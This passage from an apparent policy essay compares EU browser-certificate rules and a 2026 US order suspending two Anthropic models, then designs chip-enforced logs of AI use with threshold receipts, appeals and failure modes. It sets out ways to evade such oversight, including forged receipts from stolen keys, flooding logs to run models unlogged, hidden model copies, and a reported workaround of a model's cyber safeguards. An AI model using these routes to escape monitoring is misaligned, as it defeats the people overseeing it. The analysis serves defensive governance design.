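The European Union tried to restrict this power through Article 45 of eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification. The article concerns qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which identify the person or company behind a website. Authorities supervised by national governments issue them. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025) explains that QWACs had existed since 2014 but were little used outside financial services. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise them and display the identity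 information.

Supporters argued that browser makers acted as both competitors and regulators. Google, for example, issues certificates to its cloud customers and also decides which rival certificate authorities Chrome will trust. Browser makers also wanted certificates to expire after 90 days instead of 13 months, and European authorities that disliked the change had nobody to appeal to. A public supervisor would at least answer to elected governments.

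According to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023), Mozilla said any member state could issue certificates for intercepting traffic and use them against citizens anywhere in the EU. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) warned that the article could hold back web security for decades by stopping browsers from enforcing some of their requirements. The Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the Web* (2023) objected that the plan moved decisions about whom to trust from browsers to governments. By 8 November 2023, 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries had signed an open letter against the plan.

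Opponents of the draft had a strong case based on past incidents. Browsers had removed certificate authorities after governments issued fraudulent certificates, and the draft could have given a national supervisor the final decision on such a removal. Official approval did not guarantee safety either, since DigiNotar, the certificate authority behind the false Google certificate used in Iran in 2011, had also issued qualified certificates.

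The final regulation, adopted in 2024, was a compromise. Browsers must recognise QWACs, according to Better Regulation's *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication* (2024). Browser makers may act against particular certificates only if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. Better Regulation's *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (2024) shows that they must then explain their action in writing to the Commission, the supervisor, the certificate holder and the issuing authority.

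However, the European Union added a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, that leaves browser makers free to secure web traffic as they think best. In a statement attached to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), the Commission said it understood the article the same way. Opponents had doubted that a recital would protect browsers if a court thought it contradicted the articles.

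The technical standards eased that worry. Dikshit and colleagues explain that a website can use a QWAC as its ordinary certificate only if the issuing authority is on the browser's own list as well as the government's. Alternatively, the website can secure its connection with an ordinary certificate and attach a separate QWAC that only states its identity. In October 2025 Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, asked the European Commission to exempt European authorities from joining browsers' programmes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) adopted the standard without that exemption. The regulation applies from 6 January 2027, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) says Firefox supports QWACs from version 153.

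Governments can therefore decide whose identity a browser must display, while the browser's maker still decides which certificates can secure a connection and can require signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). AI rules could divide power similarly. A government might certify which developers are trustworthy but have no control over whether a chip accepts a valid log receipt.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

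On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent it an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer. It also asked AWS to revoke access for all users, which AWS announced the same day, according to InfoQ.

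An order about foreigners affected Americans too because the models were part of many other products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company could break such an order without anyone logging in to Claude, for instance if a foreign employee used an internal tool that sent requests to Fable 5. The law firm called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

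The department didn't tell Anthropic its specific concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government may have had evidence it couldn't safely share, and waiting for a court hearing could be dangerous if a model helped attackers. But outsiders couldn't judge whether this was such a case.

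The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days before the order ended, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had first agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government.

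The order may also have made other companies more compliant. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with clear and fair procedures. Critics quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary and suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic for their dispute over military uses. They had no proof of that motive, but the government couldn't easily disprove it without published criteria. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished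 a framework in August for later models and declined to publish it.

Google gave Entrust's customers more than four months' notice, while Anthropic's customers lost access within hours. The government also needed to write only to Anthropic, because Anthropic could instruct the cloud hosts itself.

Anthropic had just begun to require retained records for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Accepting that requirement did not protect customers from losing access for another reason. The order applied only to foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff could still use the models internally. The government could cut off the public overnight without restricting most of the people whose unlogged use would be hardest to detect.

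### Hubs that can watch and exclude

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in 2019 how states gain this kind of power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers benefit most from joining the hub that others already use. Companies usually build these hubs to save time and money. A state can later use a hub for political ends if it has legal authority over the hub and institutions capable of using that authority. It can collect information about everyone who uses the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut its opponents off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

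One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks around the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from SWIFT's American data centre. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, after pressure from the United States. Banks had joined SWIFT to send payments cheaply, but membership made them easier for governments to watch and exclude.

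A compulsory log of AI use could create both effects. Its operator could see who was using which model, and could stop them if the chips needed a receipt before they would run. The June order used only the chokepoint effect. If the government had also controlled a log of all AI use, it could have searched the log for its critics and cut them off individually, which would have attracted much less attention than disabling a model for everyone.

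Using a hub to coerce others can weaken it, because people start looking for alternatives. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June order encouraged other countries to develop their own models or to rely more on models with public weights. RANE similarly warned that American restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign customers. People can run models with public weights on their own machines, where no provider can require logging. Each misuse of the power to refuse could therefore lead to more unlogged AI use.

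### Narrowing the grounds for refusal

Published criteria would make it harder for officials to invent a reason after choosing a target. RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold for reviewing new models before release with the EU AI Office's powers to demand access to models, which are set out in law. However, a plotter can also read published criteria and look for an exemption that fits. The criteria must also be specific. Chrome's test of "value" was public, but Entrust could not have calculated in advance whether it would pass.

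Under the narrowest criterion, a chip would refuse a request only if it lacked a receipt, whatever the prompt contained. The chip would only check a signature, so a government could not use it to block requests about a protest or a rival party. But the chip would also run a logged request for a coup plan, and investigators would have to notice the log entry in time. Other safeguards, such as training the model to decline harmful requests, would still have to deal with content.

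This criterion doesn't help much if the log's operator can choose whom to serve. A government that wanted to silence a journalist could order the operator not to sign that journalist's entries, and the chip would then refuse for an apparently neutral reason. To prevent this, the operator should have to sign every correctly formed entry, and the user's identity should be encrypted so that only an independent auditor can read it. The operator could still tell which company had sent an entry, but not which person. However, it also couldn't reject a false identity immediately, so a plotter might use one until an auditor discovered it.

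### Dividing control

Using several independent logs stops any single operator from blocking people. Suppose there are *n* logs and a chip needs receipts from any *k* of them. A plotter must corrupt *k* logs to run a request that no honest log has recorded. To block an honest user, someone must stop *n* − *k* + 1 logs, which leaves only *k* − 1, too few for the chip to run the request.

| Receipts needed | Corrupt logs needed to hide a request | Logs that must refuse to block a user |
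|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed number of logs, better protection against hidden use means worse protection against censorship. Only adding logs can improve both. The logs should also be in different countries, or one government could control enough of them to allow hidden use or censorship. A round trip to a log 6,000 kilometres away adds a small delay of at least 60 milliseconds.

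Someone must still decide which logs the chips accept. A single government with that power could remove any log whose operator disobeyed it. Petrie and colleagues, who propose enclosures for chips, suggest that any change to the enclosures' rules should require signatures from several major states or a large majority of participating states. They concede that a global system for controlling computing "would have significant potential for abuse", but expect joint approval to limit the rules to matters on which rival states agree.

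This approval would slow down repairs. If engineers found a way to run prompts without receipts, plotters could exploit it while governments argued about the fix. A minority of states might also gain a veto over everyone's chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the enclosure could block a chip that has not installed an update in, for example, the last three months. If five of seven states had to sign each update, any three could stop all the chips by withholding their signatures until the three months ran out.

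The chips could instead keep following the last approved rules until a new version arrived. That would remove the threat of a shutdown, but an owner could avoid a security fix by never installing it. A compromise would let a smaller group of states approve security fixes, while changes to the grounds for refusal would still need five signatures.

Joint control over chips wouldn't have prevented the June order, because the Commerce Department sent it to the developer. The shared custody of the weights described earlier could keep an existing server running if a government pressured one custodian, but it couldn't make Anthropic accept customers' requests. A country that wants to be safe from such an order needs a working copy of the model under its own control.

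### Protected uses and appeals

Petrie and colleagues describe a way to provide such a copy. A developer could place a sealed model on chips in another country. That country could then use the model privately and without fear of losing access, but couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. If Britain had held a sealed copy of Fable 5 in June, its hospitals might have kept using it. But nobody could have withdrawn the copy if the British government had later misused it.

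Petrie and colleagues also include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules for their chips. For a logging system, these might be modest uses of older models, which would have to stay available whatever happened to the log. This would make people less vulnerable to threats of being cut off. In June, Anthropic's customers could at least fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. But a limit on the amount of use would not stop a few plotters from asking for advice, so the guarantee should cover only models with their safeguards in place.

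A right of appeal would help people refused by mistake or out of malice. Article 45a offers a partial model, because it lets a browser maker block a suspicious certificate immediately but requires it to give written reasons to those affected. An appeal about a missing receipt could be quick, since the user could produce the receipt or ask the log operators to show that they had received the entry. The appeal body would have to be independent of both the government and the log operators. Otherwise, the party that cut someone off might be reviewing its own decision.

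Regulators would also have to decide whether access continues during an appeal. If it does, a plotter can file a hopeless appeal and finish the plan before the ruling, but if it stops, an honest company may suffer heavy losses before it wins. Customers using a released model with safeguards could reasonably keep access during an appeal. An executive using an unrestricted internal copy should have to wait, because delaying one person's research does far less harm than an unrecorded attempt to take power.

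A bolder safeguard would remove the power to refuse. Petrie and colleagues note that their chips would give states no new power to coerce if they only verified how people used them and never blocked anything. Auditors could still receive evidence of unlogged use, but by then the executive would already have the plan.

### When someone attacks the log

Someone who wants to get around the log, or to stop other people's AI, may attack the log directly. The result then depends largely on whether the chips fail open (keep running without the log) or fail closed (stop running).

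| Attack | If the chips fail open | If the chips fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers flood the logs with traffic so that they can't reply | Anyone can use the models unlogged until the logs recover | All use that needs a receipt stops |
| A government orders the logs to stop signing | The government's own staff can use the models unlogged | The government can switch off other people's AI |
| A thief steals enough signing keys to forge receipts | The chips accept the forged receipts | The chips accept the forged receipts |

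Neither setting helps against stolen keys, because the check appears to succeed. The best defences are to require several receipts, keep each log's key in separate hardware, and let a small group suspend a log quickly. But if chips need receipts from two of three logs and the group suspends one, either of the remaining two can block everyone.

When no receipts arrive at all, whether to fail closed depends on what people are using the models for. Let *S* be the harm from stopping the models during an outage, *H* the harm if someone exploits the outage for a serious plot, and *u* the chance that someone does. Failing closed is better if *uH* > *S*, or equivalently if *u* > *S*/*H*.

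Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing one developer's research for an hour costs $1 million, while a plot using its unrestricted model could do $10 billion of damage. Failing closed is then worthwhile if *u* is above one in 10,000. If an hour's outage for customers costs $200 million and misuse of a model with safeguards could do $1 billion of damage, failing closed is worthwhile only if *u* is above 20%.

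An engineer shouldn't estimate *u* from how often people misuse AI on an ordinary day. Most outages are accidents, but an attacker may cause one to use a model unlogged, and *u* may then be close to one. Even if the chips couldn't tell an attack from an accident, a sensible design would have unrestricted internal models fail closed. Customers' models could fail open, with each machine saving its entries and sending them once the logs recovered.

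Making every model stop when its logs fail could also help a plotter who already had a secret copy of a model on older chips. The plotter could disable the logs to stop the AI that other people were using to defend computer networks or investigate the plot, while the secret copy kept running. Defenders would therefore need some models that work without the logs, even though anyone who gained control of the machines running them could use them without leaving a public record.
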